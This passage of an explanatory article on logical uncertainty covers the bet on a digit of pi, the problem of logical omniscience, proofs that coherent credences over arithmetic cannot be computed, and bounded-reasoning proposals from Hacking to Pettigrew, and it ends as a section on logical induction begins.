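# Logical Uncertainty and Bounded Knowledge in Decision-Making Agents

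## Acting on mathematical questions that are not yet settled

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a question that logic or computation settles but that an agent has not yet worked out. An agent here is any person or machine that holds beliefs and chooses actions. A chess player who cannot tell whether a move allows checkmate is logically uncertain, and so is a programmer who has read every line of a program but does not know what it will print. The standard theories of rational choice and of knowledge cannot represent either case because they assume logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows, or is certain of, every logical consequence of what it knows. Philosophers have objected to this assumption since the 1960s.

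### A bet on a digit of pi

Someone offers an agent a ticket at a price of 4. The ticket pays 10 if the ten-billionth decimal digit of pi is even and nothing if it is odd. The agent has no list of digits to consult. It can buy the ticket, decline it, or first pay a fee *c* to compute the digit, then buy if the digit is even and decline if it is odd.

| Action | Net result if the digit is even | Net result if the digit is odd |
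| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy now | 6 | −4 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Compute, then choose | 6 − *c* | −*c* |

The best action depends on *p*, the agent's credence that the digit is even. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by the agent's credence in that result. If the values are the sums of money, buying now has an expected utility of 6*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 4. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so buying now is better than declining whenever *p* is above 0.4. Computing first has an expected utility of 6*p* − *c*.

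Most people would put *p* at about one half. At that credence the ticket is worth buying, and it also seems worth paying a small fee to learn the digit first (a later section covers how large that fee can be).

### Why coherence leaves nothing to compute

Standard decision theory does not permit a credence of one half here, because it requires credences to be coherent, meaning they obey the axioms of probability. *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience* (Smithies, 2015) gives the axioms informally: no credence is below 0, every necessary truth has credence 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. When "necessary" means "true by logic", an agent that satisfies these axioms is certain of all logical truths and at least as confident of each consequence of a claim as of the claim itself.

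If an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, coherence requires it to be certain, and correct, about whether a given digit of pi is even. This holds even though logicians usually don't count arithmetic as part of logic. Let *A* be the conjunction of the axioms used to calculate the digit, let *E* be the claim that the digit is even, and suppose that *E* is true. Then *A* entails *E*, so *A* and not-*E* cannot both be true, and the credences in these two claims add up to the credence in "*A* or not-*E*", which is at most 1. Since the agent has credence 1 in *A*, it must have credence 0 in not-*E* and therefore credence 1 in *E*. If the digit is odd, the same argument gives *E* a credence of 0.

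In the table, if *p* is 1, buying at once yields 6 and computing first yields 6 − *c*. If *p* is 0, declining yields 0 and computing first yields −*c*. Either way, computing first leaves the agent worse off by the fee, *c*. It would therefore gain nothing from a free computation and should refuse any that carries a fee, however small the fee and however large the stakes.

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a more dramatic example with the same structure. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson has never thought about the problem, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is obviously permissible. But the usual theory represents Watson as already certain of the solution, so looking takes slight effort for no gain and fails to maximize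 expected utility. Elga and Rayo add that the problem arises whether credences attach to sentences or to propositions, understood as sets of possibilities. A sentence that states the solution is a logical truth, and the proposition it expresses holds in every possibility, so each gets credence 1.

### Knowledge as truth in every world considered possible

Logicians who study knowledge run into the same difficulty without using numbers. Their standard model starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. An agent considers a world possible when the agent's information does not rule it out. Under the usual definition, which Halpern and Pucella give in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, the agent knows φ, written *K*φ, exactly when φ is true in all the worlds it considers possible.

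Suppose that an agent knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. In each world it considers possible, φ is true and so is the implication. Possible worlds obey the laws of logic, so ψ is true in each of these worlds as well, and by the definition the agent knows ψ:

(*K*φ ∧ *K*(φ → ψ)) → *K*ψ

The argument applies again to whatever follows from ψ, and so on without limit. The agent also knows every tautology, since a tautology is true in all worlds. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it absurd to conclude that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic knows all its theorems. The result also causes practical problems in computer security. Halpern and Pucella mention adversaries who cannot factor a large number. An omniscient adversary would know the factors on seeing the number, so a model built on this definition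 cannot explain why a code that relies on the difficulty of factoring is safe.

Halpern and Pucella review four ways to loosen the definition of knowledge. The first lists the sentences that the agent knows. The second requires the agent to be aware of a sentence, which must also be true in all the agent's worlds. The third counts a sentence as known if the agent's own algorithm returns "Yes" for it. The fourth admits impossible worlds, in which a contradiction may hold. In their most permissive versions, though, all four can describe an agent that knows exactly the sentences in any given finite set. Such an agent might know "*p* and *q*" without knowing *p*. These versions therefore preserve no laws specific to knowledge, not even those that any competent reasoner satisfies.

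### What settles a mathematical question

A second ticket, on the same terms as the digit ticket, pays 10 if a coin under a cup shows heads. The agent's uncertainty about the coin is empirical, because it lacks a fact about the world that thinking cannot supply. Standard theory treats this ticket sensibly, allowing a credence of one half and giving a peek under the cup a positive value. With the digit, the agent has all the information it needs but has not worked out the answer. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, asks what a fair bet would be in such cases, for unproved mathematical statements in general. The two kinds of uncertainty differ in the sort of question at issue, not in how the agent finds the answer, since Watson can end his uncertainty about a logic problem by reading a piece of paper.

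AI systems also face unsettled mathematical questions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes an agent that meets an unfamiliar program and needs a degree of confidence about what the program will do before any proof is available. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers statements that a calculated probability lies between two bounds. It explains that enough computation would show each statement to be true or false, so when a predictor gives one a probability strictly between 0 and 1, that probability reflects the limits of its computing resources.

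A few terms from logic and computer science make "settled" precise. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. A sentence is provable in it when some finite proof from the axioms ends in that sentence, and refutable when its negation is provable. Kurt Gödel showed that, if the axioms are consistent, some sentences are neither provable nor refutable. The sentence about the digit is one or the other, because anyone with enough time could write out the calculation of the digit as a proof of the sentence or of its negation.

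A function is computable if some program stops with the right answer for every input. The function that gives the digit of pi at each position is computable, but the function that sorts sentences into provable and unprovable is not. A program can search through all proofs and will find one if it exists, but if there is none, the search never ends. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine natural ways of defining coherent credences over the language of arithmetic and find that no program can compute the resulting numbers, for reasons given in the next section.

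A computable answer can still take a lot of computation to find. A program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and theorists often use this as a rough test of whether a computation is feasible. The ten-billionth position takes eleven symbols to write down. Adding one more zero makes the standard methods for finding the digit take at least ten times as many steps, so their running time is not polynomial in the length of the question. The agent with the ticket has a question that is provable or refutable and a program that would answer it, but running the program takes many steps.

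### Omniscience as an ideal

Many defenders of the standard theories say that these theories describe an ideal. Physics students first learn how bodies move without friction, then add friction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* sets out the parallel argument for rationality, in which we first find the standard that an agent without limits would meet and then judge real agents by how close they come to it. On this view, an adult who checks many beliefs for consistency does better than a child who checks few.

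Nobody comes very near. The same entry reports a calculation by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak about an agent with only 140 logically independent beliefs. A full check for consistency would involve about 1.4 × 10^42 items and would occupy an extremely fast supercomputer for 20 billion years. (The entry calls the items pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The figure is 2^140, the number of ways of marking all of them true or false.)

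Smithies holds that logical omniscience is a true account of how an agent ideally ought to reason. He rejects the reading that treats it as a side effect of convenient mathematics, like the false but harmless assumption in ecologists' predator-prey models that the number of animals is continuous. Richard Foley objected that knowing every empirical fact would also be an improvement, yet no one thinks that ignorance of such facts is a failure of rationality. Smithies replies that a demon who fills someone's senses with illusions leaves the victim mistaken but rational, whereas a demon who makes contradictions seem true, so that the victim believes them, damages the victim's rationality.

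That seems right about contradictions but much less persuasive about the ten-billionth digit of pi, since not knowing it doesn't seem to be a defect of reason at all. Smithies accepts that some logical ignorance is excusable by ordinary standards of rationality, which allow for human limits. He maintains only that logical ignorance is never excusable by ideal standards.

Robert Stalnaker, who also discussed what kind of idealization omniscience could be, pointed out that computing makes no sense for an agent that already has all the consequences of its beliefs. A theory that idealizes agents in this way leaves out working things out, which is a large part of being rational. In the physics example, one can add friction back later, but here it is unclear what to add back, since the idealized agent does no reasoning that one could slow down.

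In the digit bet, the ideal credence is 1 or 0, depending on the digit. An agent with credence one half falls short of this ideal, while an agent that becomes certain on a whim and happens to be right matches it on this question. Advice to move closer to the ideal is no use to an agent that does not know which way to move, and the one action that would reveal the direction has no value in the theory. So even someone who accepts Smithies' ideal needs a further theory for the agent that has to decide about the ticket. Elga and Rayo likewise ask readers to grant that, whatever full rationality may be, it is in some sense reasonable for Watson to look at the note.

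### What a theory of action has to add

Elga and Rayo show that dropping the requirement of coherence to get that further theory gives up too much. Watson could then have a low credence in the solution, which would make looking at the note worthwhile, but an agent could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

A weaker requirement, that an agent respect only obvious entailments, still leads to logical omniscience. Under this requirement, the agent's credence in a claim cannot be higher than its credence in any obvious consequence of that claim. If each sentence in a chain obviously entails the next, the agent's credence in the last sentence must therefore be at least as high as its credence in the first. Long calculations consist of obvious steps, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit the calculation produces.

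Elga and Rayo avoid the problem by giving the agent several credence functions, each coherent and each in force under different conditions. Their example is a crossword solver who knows how to spell "dreamt" but cannot think of a word that ends in "mt". She can use what she knows about the spelling only when the word comes up. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, agrees that the problem is one of access. A poor chess player who overlooks a mate in two already knew every fact that an explanation of the mate would mention. Schwarz finds impossible worlds unhelpful here, since it is hard to say which impossible situation the player had in mind. He also thinks that dividing the mind into fragments is too crude, because people can often put two or three relevant facts together but fail with seven or eight. "Access" is a slightly odd word for what the agent lacks in the digit bet, since it may have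 a formula that fixes every digit of pi and still need billions of operations to compute the one it wants.

Schwarz's remark about two facts and eight suggests that counting the obvious steps is another way to break the chain. If a statement about what an agent knows includes a limit on the reasoning involved, a conclusion ten steps away can fall within the limit while one a billion steps away does not. Writers usually call this limit a depth, but they measure it differently. Depending on the theory, depth is the number of inference rule applications, divisions into separate cases, layers of knowledge about knowledge, or computing steps that must happen in sequence. An agent can have a low limit on one of these counts and a high limit on another, so later sections define each kind of depth where it comes up.

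## Probabilities for sentences not yet proved or refuted

Even a machine with unlimited time and memory for each question could not have coherent credences about arithmetic. If an agent is certain of the Peano axioms, coherence requires it to assign 1 to every theorem and 0 to every refutable sentence, and no program computes a function that does this. Weaker requirements are easier to meet, but a requirement that covers only obvious inferences tends to imply full coherence. Any proposal for credences in unproved sentences must address both problems.

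### Why no program computes coherent credences

A credence can be any real number from 0 to 1, and many of these have endless decimals that a program could never finish printing. Mercier and colleagues therefore call a credence function computable if some program, given any sentence and whole number *n*, always stops and outputs a fraction within 2^−*n* of the credence in that sentence.

Such a program would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, with the remaining sentences falling on either side. A credence of 1 would not identify a theorem, because the function might also give credence 1 to some sentences that are neither provable nor refutable. Mercier and colleagues say roughly, in their conclusion, that the program would reveal which sentences are theorems, which no program can do. Separating the theorems from the refutable sentences is also impossible, but showing this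 takes a further argument.

1. Ask the program for the credence in a sentence to within 1/4. The answer is at least 3/4 for a theorem and at most 1/4 for a refutable sentence. Let *S* be a program that outputs "yes" when the answer is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. *S* always stops, with "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.
2. For any program *e*, let σ(*e*) be the sentence "program *e*, run on its own text, stops and outputs 0". A run that stops is a finite calculation, which one can write out as a proof. If the run outputs 0, then σ(*e*) is provable. If it outputs 1, then σ(*e*) is refutable.
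3. Build a program *d* that takes the text of any program *e*, forms σ(*e*) and runs *S* on it. If *S* outputs "yes", *d* outputs 1. If *S* outputs "no", *d* outputs 0.
4. Run *d* on its own text. If it outputs 0, then σ(*d*) is provable, so *S* outputs "yes" and *d* outputs 1. If it outputs 1, then σ(*d*) is refutable, so *S* outputs "no" and *d* outputs 0. Both cases are contradictory, yet *d* must output one or the other because *S* always stops. So there is no such *S*, and no such credence function.

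These steps work regardless of how credences add up. They also work without exact certainty, because a credence of at least 0.9 in every theorem and at most 0.1 in every refutable sentence is enough to build *S*. The argument therefore also applies to an agent that is only nearly right about all of arithmetic.

The argument depends on the function covering infinitely many sentences. For any finite list, a program could store the right credences in a table. The agent with the ticket can still calculate whether its digit of pi is even, but it can't have a general method that would do the same for every provable or refutable sentence.

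### Credences tied to truth

Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, studied credences over the language of arithmetic enlarged with symbols for empirical matters, such as the result of each toss of a coin. All the possible worlds in their framework contain the same ordinary whole numbers and differ only in the empirical facts. Mercier and colleagues state the conditions on a credence function *P* as follows:

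- If a sentence is true in all these worlds, its credence is 1.
- If no world makes both φ and ψ true, the credence in "φ or ψ" is the sum of the credences in φ and in ψ.
- *P*(∃*x* ψ(*x*)) is the limit, as *n* grows, of *P*(ψ(0) ∨ … ∨ ψ(*n*)). In words, the credence that some number has a property is the limit of the credences that one of the numbers up to *n* has it.

Logicians call the last of these the Gaifman condition. Because the worlds agree about arithmetic, the first condition gives credence 1 to every arithmetical truth, including those that cannot be proved from the Peano axioms. This setup is meant for an agent that is uncertain about data and uses arithmetic to help describe it.

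*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) proves, for a higher-order logic, that some probabilities satisfy all of its criteria, and gives explicit constructions. However, a mathematical construction can be explicit even if no program could carry it out.

Gaifman and Snir's credences are much further from computable than the argument about *S* suggests. A function is arithmetically definable if some formula in the language of arithmetic fixes its values, or approximations to them. Every computable function is definable, but so are many others, because a formula can contain phrases like "for every number" that no program could check case by case. For example, a formula can define which programs eventually stop, although no program can compute this.

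Alfred Tarski showed that arithmetical truth is not definable even in this generous sense. Sentences have code numbers, so a formula can be about sentences. If some formula held for the code numbers of true sentences and no others, one could build a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not hold for that sentence's own code number. That sentence would be true exactly when it was not true, so no such formula exists.

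From this, Mercier and colleagues derive the limit on *P*. Suppose a formula defines a function *g*(φ, *n*) that approximates *P*(φ) to within 2^−*n*. Then another formula expresses that, for every *n*, *g*(φ, *n*) is within 2^−*n* of 1. The sentences of arithmetic that satisfy this second formula are exactly those with credence 1, which are exactly the true ones. The second formula would therefore define arithmetical truth, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

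Gaifman and Snir knew of this result and proposed counting *P* as definable whenever its values on simple empirical sentences are definable, since those values fix all the rest. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the reason for including arithmetic in the language, because the credences then have definable values only where arithmetic hardly appears. For the digit of pi, the framework allows only a credence of 1 or 0.

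The Gaifman condition forces *P* to match truth in arithmetic even without the shared whole numbers. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a short calculation proves each instance, so the credence that the claim holds for all even numbers up to *n* is 1 for every *n*. The Gaifman condition then makes the credence in the general claim 1 as well, whether or not a proof of it exists. Mercier and colleagues extend this reasoning to sentences with more and more alternating quantifiers ("for every … there is …") and find that *P* must match truth for every sentence of arithmetic. They also show that the condition follows from the other two whenever the worlds share one list of named objects, so dropping it requires giving up the shared whole numbers as well.

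### Credences tied to provability

Mercier and colleagues therefore replace truth with proof. Their weaker framework has only two conditions. A provable sentence must have credence 1, and the credences of two sentences must add up when the axioms refute their conjunction.

Some credence functions of this kind are definable. One construction starts with all the theorems and goes through a list of every sentence in the language, adding each sentence if it is consistent with the collection so far and adding its negation otherwise. It then gives credence 1 to every sentence in the collection and 0 to all others. Running the construction from different assumptions about the empirical facts and averaging the results with fixed weights produces credences between 0 and 1 that change in response to evidence.

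A program can approach these credences by treating a sentence as consistent with the collection until it finds a contradiction. Its guesses about any one sentence eventually stop changing, but it cannot tell when they have. Mercier and colleagues conclude that such credences are useless in practice. Statisticians also rely on limiting results, but they usually know something about how fast an estimate converges. Here the agent never learns how far its current credence is from the right one, or even whether it is too high or too low.

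No function that meets the two conditions is computable. The argument about *S* already shows this, but Mercier and colleagues give a different proof that uses the fact that credences add up. If *P* were computable, a program could go through all the sentences and choose each one or its negation, keeping the credence in the conjunction of its choices above 0. At least one option would always work, because the credences in the two longer conjunctions add up to the credence in the conjunction so far. The program could find an option that works by computing both credences more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0. The choices would form a consistent, computable set of sentences that includes every theorem and settles every question in the language. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out any such set.

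It is reasonable to require computable credences in other settings. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* that computable probabilities are a fitting model of bounded reasoners who learn from a stream of observations. The difficulty comes from combining computability with certainty about every theorem of arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues suggest requiring less, for instance that an agent that has learned both *A* and that *A* implies *B* should be certain of *B*.

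### Why obvious steps are not a safe stopping point

This suggestion covers a single inference, so it looks modest. Applied to all of an agent's credences at once, it runs into the chain argument of Elga and Rayo from the previous section, in which obvious steps add up to an unobvious one. In symbols, if each of the sentences *A*₁ to *A*ₙ obviously entails the next and the credence function *q* respects each step, then

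*q*(*A*₁) ≤ *q*(*A*₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(*A*ₙ).

A line in a real calculation often depends on several earlier lines. The chain still holds if each *A*ₖ is the conjunction of the axioms and all the lines so far.

One might weaken the chain by letting the credence in an obvious consequence fall short of the credence in its premise by up to 0.01. An agent certain of *A*₁ must then have a credence of at least 0.99 in *A*₂. After 50 steps the minimum is 0.5, and after 100 steps it is 0, so the rule no longer constrains the agent's credence in that sentence. At first sight this suits a theory of limited agents, which should set tight requirements for consequences a few steps away and loose ones for those many steps away.

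But the tolerance also permits blatant errors. An agent could have credence 0.51 that it is sunny and windy but only 0.50 that it is sunny. It would then pay 0.51 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is sunny and windy, and sell for 0.50 a ticket that pays 1 if it is sunny. Someone who makes both trades with the agent gains 1.01 if it is sunny without wind and 0.01 otherwise. The agent loses in every case, and raising the stakes can make the loss arbitrarily large.

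The rule is also the same whether or not the agent has done any reasoning. A mathematician who has just checked all 50 steps and one who has never seen the proof may both have a credence of 0.5 in the conclusion. A smaller tolerance does not help. With a tolerance of one ten-billionth per step, the rule still requires a credence of at least 0.9 in everything a billion steps from the axioms, which is close to omniscience for practical purposes. A tolerance large enough to excuse the agent from long calculations also permits obvious errors.

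### Hacking and the logical facts an agent knows

Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an agent's credences need to respect only the logical facts it knows. Dogramaci (2018) reports in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that, on Hacking's view, an agent must have credence 1 in a logical truth only if it knows that the sentence is a logical truth. It must add its credences in two claims to get its credence that one of them is true only if it knows that the claims exclude each other. The agent with the ticket knows that the digit is either even or odd and can't be both, so its credences in the two must add up to 1. It doesn't know which is right, so it may put one half on each.

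This removes the computability problem, because an agent knows only finitely many logical facts at any time, and a table can hold them. If the agent has never considered σ(*d*), the rules do not constrain its credence in that sentence, even if the sentence is a theorem, so the argument that uses the program *S* no longer applies.

Chains of obvious steps also cause less trouble, although they still cause some. If the agent knows all 50 links of a chain, its credences must satisfy each inequality and therefore the whole chain, even if the agent has not noticed that the links join up. But an agent that has not calculated the digit knows almost none of the links, because it has not written down the lines they connect. Hacking therefore requires more of an agent the more reasoning it has already done.

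The drawback is that almost nothing requires the agent to reason. Hacking refused to assume that an agent recognizes even the simplest consequences of what it knows. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* quotes him calling the resulting notion of entailment a "degenerate concept with no closure conditions". Hacking hoped that betting would constrain the agent instead, since an agent should not accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss when the bookmaker knows no more than the agent does. Ellery Eells replied that a bookmaker with the same knowledge will overlook the same incoherence. An agent would then count as rational as long as it was unaware of its mistakes.

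Dogramaci amends the proposal in two ways. First, the requirements depend on what the agent is in a position to know, so they still apply to an agent who refuses to draw an easy conclusion. Second, they apply only to sentences that the agent considers or ought to consider. This idea comes from Gilbert Harman, who warned against cluttering the mind with pointless consequences. Dogramaci tests the amended proposal on an example from David Christensen, in which Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and confident that she is near one, but not confident that she is in danger. Christensen and Smithies think that faulting Kelly for this mistake leads eventually to requiring omniscience. Dogramaci answers that Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger but need not care about Fermat's Last Theorem.

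With these repairs, an agent that considers only the first and last sentences of a 50-step chain may disagree with the chain, because it can't know the connection without a proof. If it considers all 51 sentences at once, it must respect every link and therefore the whole chain, which seems a fair demand on someone who has just read the proof line by line. However, the repairs depend heavily on the phrase "in a position to know", which now serves most of the purpose that "obvious" served before. Dogramaci concedes that the phrase has no obvious analysis.

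### Smaller languages

Daniel Garber (1983) started from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers knew of an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, a slow advance in the point where the planet is closest to the sun, long before Einstein derived it from his equations for gravity. The derivation seemed to support the equations. Yet a coherent agent would already have been certain that the equations entail the anomaly, so it could not have learned this from the derivation.

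Garber restricts the agent's credences to a language suited to the problem. He adds sentences of the form "*H* entails *E*" and treats each one as having no internal structure. The agent can have a credence of 0.3 in such a sentence, learn that it is true, and then become more confident in *H*.

A program can compute credences that meet Garber's conditions if the language has finitely many basic sentences. Only truth-functional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") applies within the language, and truth tables can settle every question in that logic. This method is slow because a table for *k* basic sentences has 2^*k* rows. With 140 basic sentences, it would be as impossible to carry out as the consistency check that Cherniak described.

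The chain argument still applies within this language. Easy truth-functional steps can lead to a tautology that nobody would recognise, and Garber's agent must be certain of it. Eells made this objection, and Skipper and Bjerring add that it points to a mistaken diagnosis: people miss logical consequences because their resources for reasoning are limited, not because their vocabulary is small. For the digit of pi, however, Garber's agent may give a middling credence to "the axioms entail that the digit is even", because that is one of the unstructured sentences.

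Haim Gaifman returned to the subject in 2004 with a method for assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements relative to a finite set of sentences. A finite set removes the computability problem, since a table can again list every credence. Whether a proof constrains the agent then depends on what is in the set. If the set contains only the first and last sentences of a 50-step proof, with nothing to connect them, the agent can have credence 1 in the first and 0.5 in the last. If it also contains the 49 sentences in between and the entailments between neighbours, those credences are incoherent.

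That dependence is somewhat appealing as a picture of calculation, because each line someone writes down adds to the stock. But Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, prefers not to assume that all of a person's logical reasoning at a given time takes place in one impoverished language.

### Learning by ruling out worlds

Pettigrew keeps the usual arguments for coherence but changes which possible worlds they cover. The betting argument is that an agent who bets according to incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that together lose money in every possible world. The accuracy argument is that for any incoherent credences, some alternative set is closer to the truth in every possible world. Following Hacking, Pettigrew applies both arguments to the worlds that are personally possible for the agent, meaning those the agent has not yet ruled out by observation,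 reasoning or some other means. The agent's credences must then be a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) that sentences have in those worlds.

Suppose an agent has credences in three sentences, *A*, *B* and *C*, and that *C* is the sentence "*A* or *B*". Before the agent notices this, all eight combinations of truth values are personally possible, and any credences are acceptable. Once it notices, only four combinations remain, and its credence in *C* must be at least as high as its credence in *A* and in *B*, and no higher than their sum. If the agent then learns that *A* and *B* can't both be true, its credence in *C* must equal the sum.

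Pettigrew also explains how the numbers should change. Suppose the agent has understood *C* and is about to find out whether *A* and *B* are both true. It puts weight 2/12 on both being true, 1/12 on *A* alone, 6/12 on *B* alone and 3/12 on neither. If it learns that they are not both true, it drops the first weight and divides the others by 10/12 so that they add up to 1 again.

| | *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* |
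| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning | 1/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| After learning that both are true | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After learning that they are not both true | 1/10 | 3/5 | 7/10 |

The agent can make this change without ever having had a credence in the sentence "*A* and *B*". Garber's case shows why Pettigrew wants this kind of learning as well as the usual kind, in which an agent becomes certain of a sentence it has already considered. A scientist who is certain of Mercury's anomaly already gives no weight to worlds where Einstein's equations hold and the anomaly is absent. Ruling those worlds out would change nothing, so the scientist needs a credence in the sentence "the equations entail the anomaly". But to grasp that sentence, the scientist must rule out worlds where it is true, the equations hold and the anomaly is absent. The scientist may never have considered a sentence that describes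 exactly those worlds.

With finitely many sentences, checking whether credences are a weighted average of the permitted truth values is a finite calculation, so a program that records what the agent has ruled out can meet Pettigrew's requirement. The chain argument is harder to answer. Suppose an agent checks the 50 links of a proof on 50 separate days, each time ruling out the worlds where that link fails. At the end, no world remains in which the first sentence is true and the last is false. The agent must therefore be at least as confident of the last sentence as of the first, even if it has never combined the links.

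Pettigrew considers a general version of this worry, that a sentence might be true in all of an agent's remaining worlds without the agent realising it, and replies that this cannot happen. The reply seems too quick, because people do not combine facts automatically, the way sets of excluded worlds combine. Schwarz's remark about two facts and eight illustrates this. Still, the demand applies only to agents that have already worked out each link, so it is far weaker than a demand for omniscience.

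Dogramaci has the opposite worry, that such requirements are empty. Whenever someone seems to violate one, we could instead say that they regard more worlds as possible than we first thought. Pettigrew answers that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes, so a person's credences can fail to match the worlds they have ruled out. Someone who has proved a formula many times has ruled out the worlds where it is false, and would be irrational to slip back to a credence of 0.5. Pettigrew also holds that agents who never bother to reason are at fault when the expected benefit of reasoning outweighs the time and effort it takes. A first-year student may reasonably doubt a logical law that a logic teacher has no excuse for doubting.

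### Rules for credences that change during reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring look for logical competence in what an agent can do next. They think the mistake lies in looking for it in the credences the agent has at one moment. A set of sentences *n*-entails *B* if one can derive *B* from it with at most *n* applications of the rules in some fixed list, and *n* is called an inference depth. Suppose the only rule takes a conjunction and returns one of its parts. Then "(*A* and *B*) and (*A* and *B*)" 1-entails "*A* and *B*", which 1-entails *A*, but the first sentence does not 1-entail *A*, because reaching *A* from it takes two applications. Their proposal avoids the chain because entailment within a limit does not carry over from link to link.

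In this model, a world is a set of sentences. Some worlds are ordinary possible worlds, and the rest can be incomplete or contradictory to any degree. The agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds that contain it. When the agent reasons for *n* steps, each incomplete or contradictory world can gain sentences that it *n*-entails, while its probability stays the same. Suppose that a world containing "it is raining" has probability 0.7, another world has probability 0.3, and neither contains "it is raining or snowing". The agent's credence in "it is raining or snowing" is then 0. After one step of reasoning, the first world can gain that sentence, which raises the credence to 0.7.

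Skipper and Bjerring prove that this holds in general. If *A* *n*-entails *B* and the agent's credence in *A* is *x*, then the agent can end up with a credence of at least *x* in *B* after at most *n* steps of reasoning. Likewise, the agent can become certain of any tautology provable in *n* steps. Combining 50 one-step results shows only that the agent could reason from the first sentence of a chain to the last in 50 steps, and implies nothing about its credences beforehand. The framework also avoids the computability problem, because it sets no logical standard for the agent's initial credences.

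That freedom is also the framework's main weakness, because an agent can be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, as long as one step of reasoning would let the agent do better. Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that the framework describes what agents can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that a formal theory should not tell agents which inferences to make, any more than it should tell them which evidence to gather, and they cite Harman's warning against cluttering the mind with trivialities.

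The example of the digit of pi shows another gap. Suppose one world contains the axioms and "the digit is even", another contains the axioms and "the digit is not even", and each has probability 1/2. Suppose also that the digit is in fact even. After enough steps, the second world can gain "the digit is even", which raises the agent's credence in that sentence to 1. But worlds never lose sentences, so the second world still contains "the digit is not even", and the agent's credence in that sentence is still 1/2. To lower it to 0, the agent must discard the contradictory world, which is the kind of learning Pettigrew describes. Pettigrew similarly suggests that Skipper and Bjerring's theory covers how an agent arrives at a logical truth, and that his own covers how the agent's credences should then change.

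Dogramaci also believes that the basic rules concern reasoning over time, but his rules are obligations, unlike Skipper and Bjerring's theorems. If an agent is considering *p* and *q*, can know that *p* is true only if *q* is, and has a lower credence in *q* than in *p*, it must raise its credence in *q* or lower its credence in *p*, and must do so because of what it knows about the two. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, but not both, must adjust the credences in each suspect's guilt until they add up to 1.

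In a chain of entailments, such a rule applies to each link only when the agent considers it, so an agent that has not reached the later links is not yet at fault. But the rule does not specify which credence to change. For example, an agent might have credences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in three sentences, where each sentence entails the next. It could raise the middle credence to 0.9 to repair the first link, then lower it to 0.2 to repair the second, which breaks the first again. It could repeat this forever while obeying the rule at every step. This loop can arise only while the first sentence is uncertain. Dogramaci assumes that an agent that can know a sentence can also know whatever follows from it by a simple step. So if the agent can know the first sentence, a separate rule of his requires a credence of 1 in each sentence of the chain as the agent considers it.

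None of these proposals favours a credence of one half in the ten-billionth digit of pi being even. Before the digit is calculated, they all equally allow 0.99, provided the agent has not ruled anything out and, where the proposal requires it, gives 0.01 to the digit being odd. A credence of 0.99 seems wrong because an agent with similar confidence about many such digits would keep losing bets on them. Ruling it out for that reason requires judging credences by their record over many questions, as logical induction does with its market-based credences.

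## Logical induction, a market in mathematical sentences

An agent with credence 0.99 that each distant digit of pi is even will pay 0.99 for a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is even. A bettor who sells it a ticket on each digit loses 0.01 when the digit is even and gains 0.99 when it is odd. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) base a theory of credences on such bets. Their agent posts a price for every sentence each day, and anyone may buy or sell at those prices. The credences are acceptable if no reasonably fast betting program can make unlimited gains from them while risking only a limited amount.

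### Prices, proofs and traders

The market sells shares in the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if φ is false. On day *n* the agent sets a price *P*ₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and this price is its credence in φ. Some program must compute all the prices, but they need not be coherent on any particular day.

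A deductive process is a program that outputs a growing list of proved sentences. *D*ₙ is the finite list it has reached by day *n*. In the standard example, *D*ₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The agent sees the list as it grows and tries to price sentences well before they appear on it.

Here, a world is any way of marking all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day *n* if it makes every sentence in *D*ₙ true. A plausible world can contain a wrong digit of pi until the deductive process proves the right one. Plausible worlds therefore resemble Pettigrew's personally possible worlds, except that only that process can rule them out.

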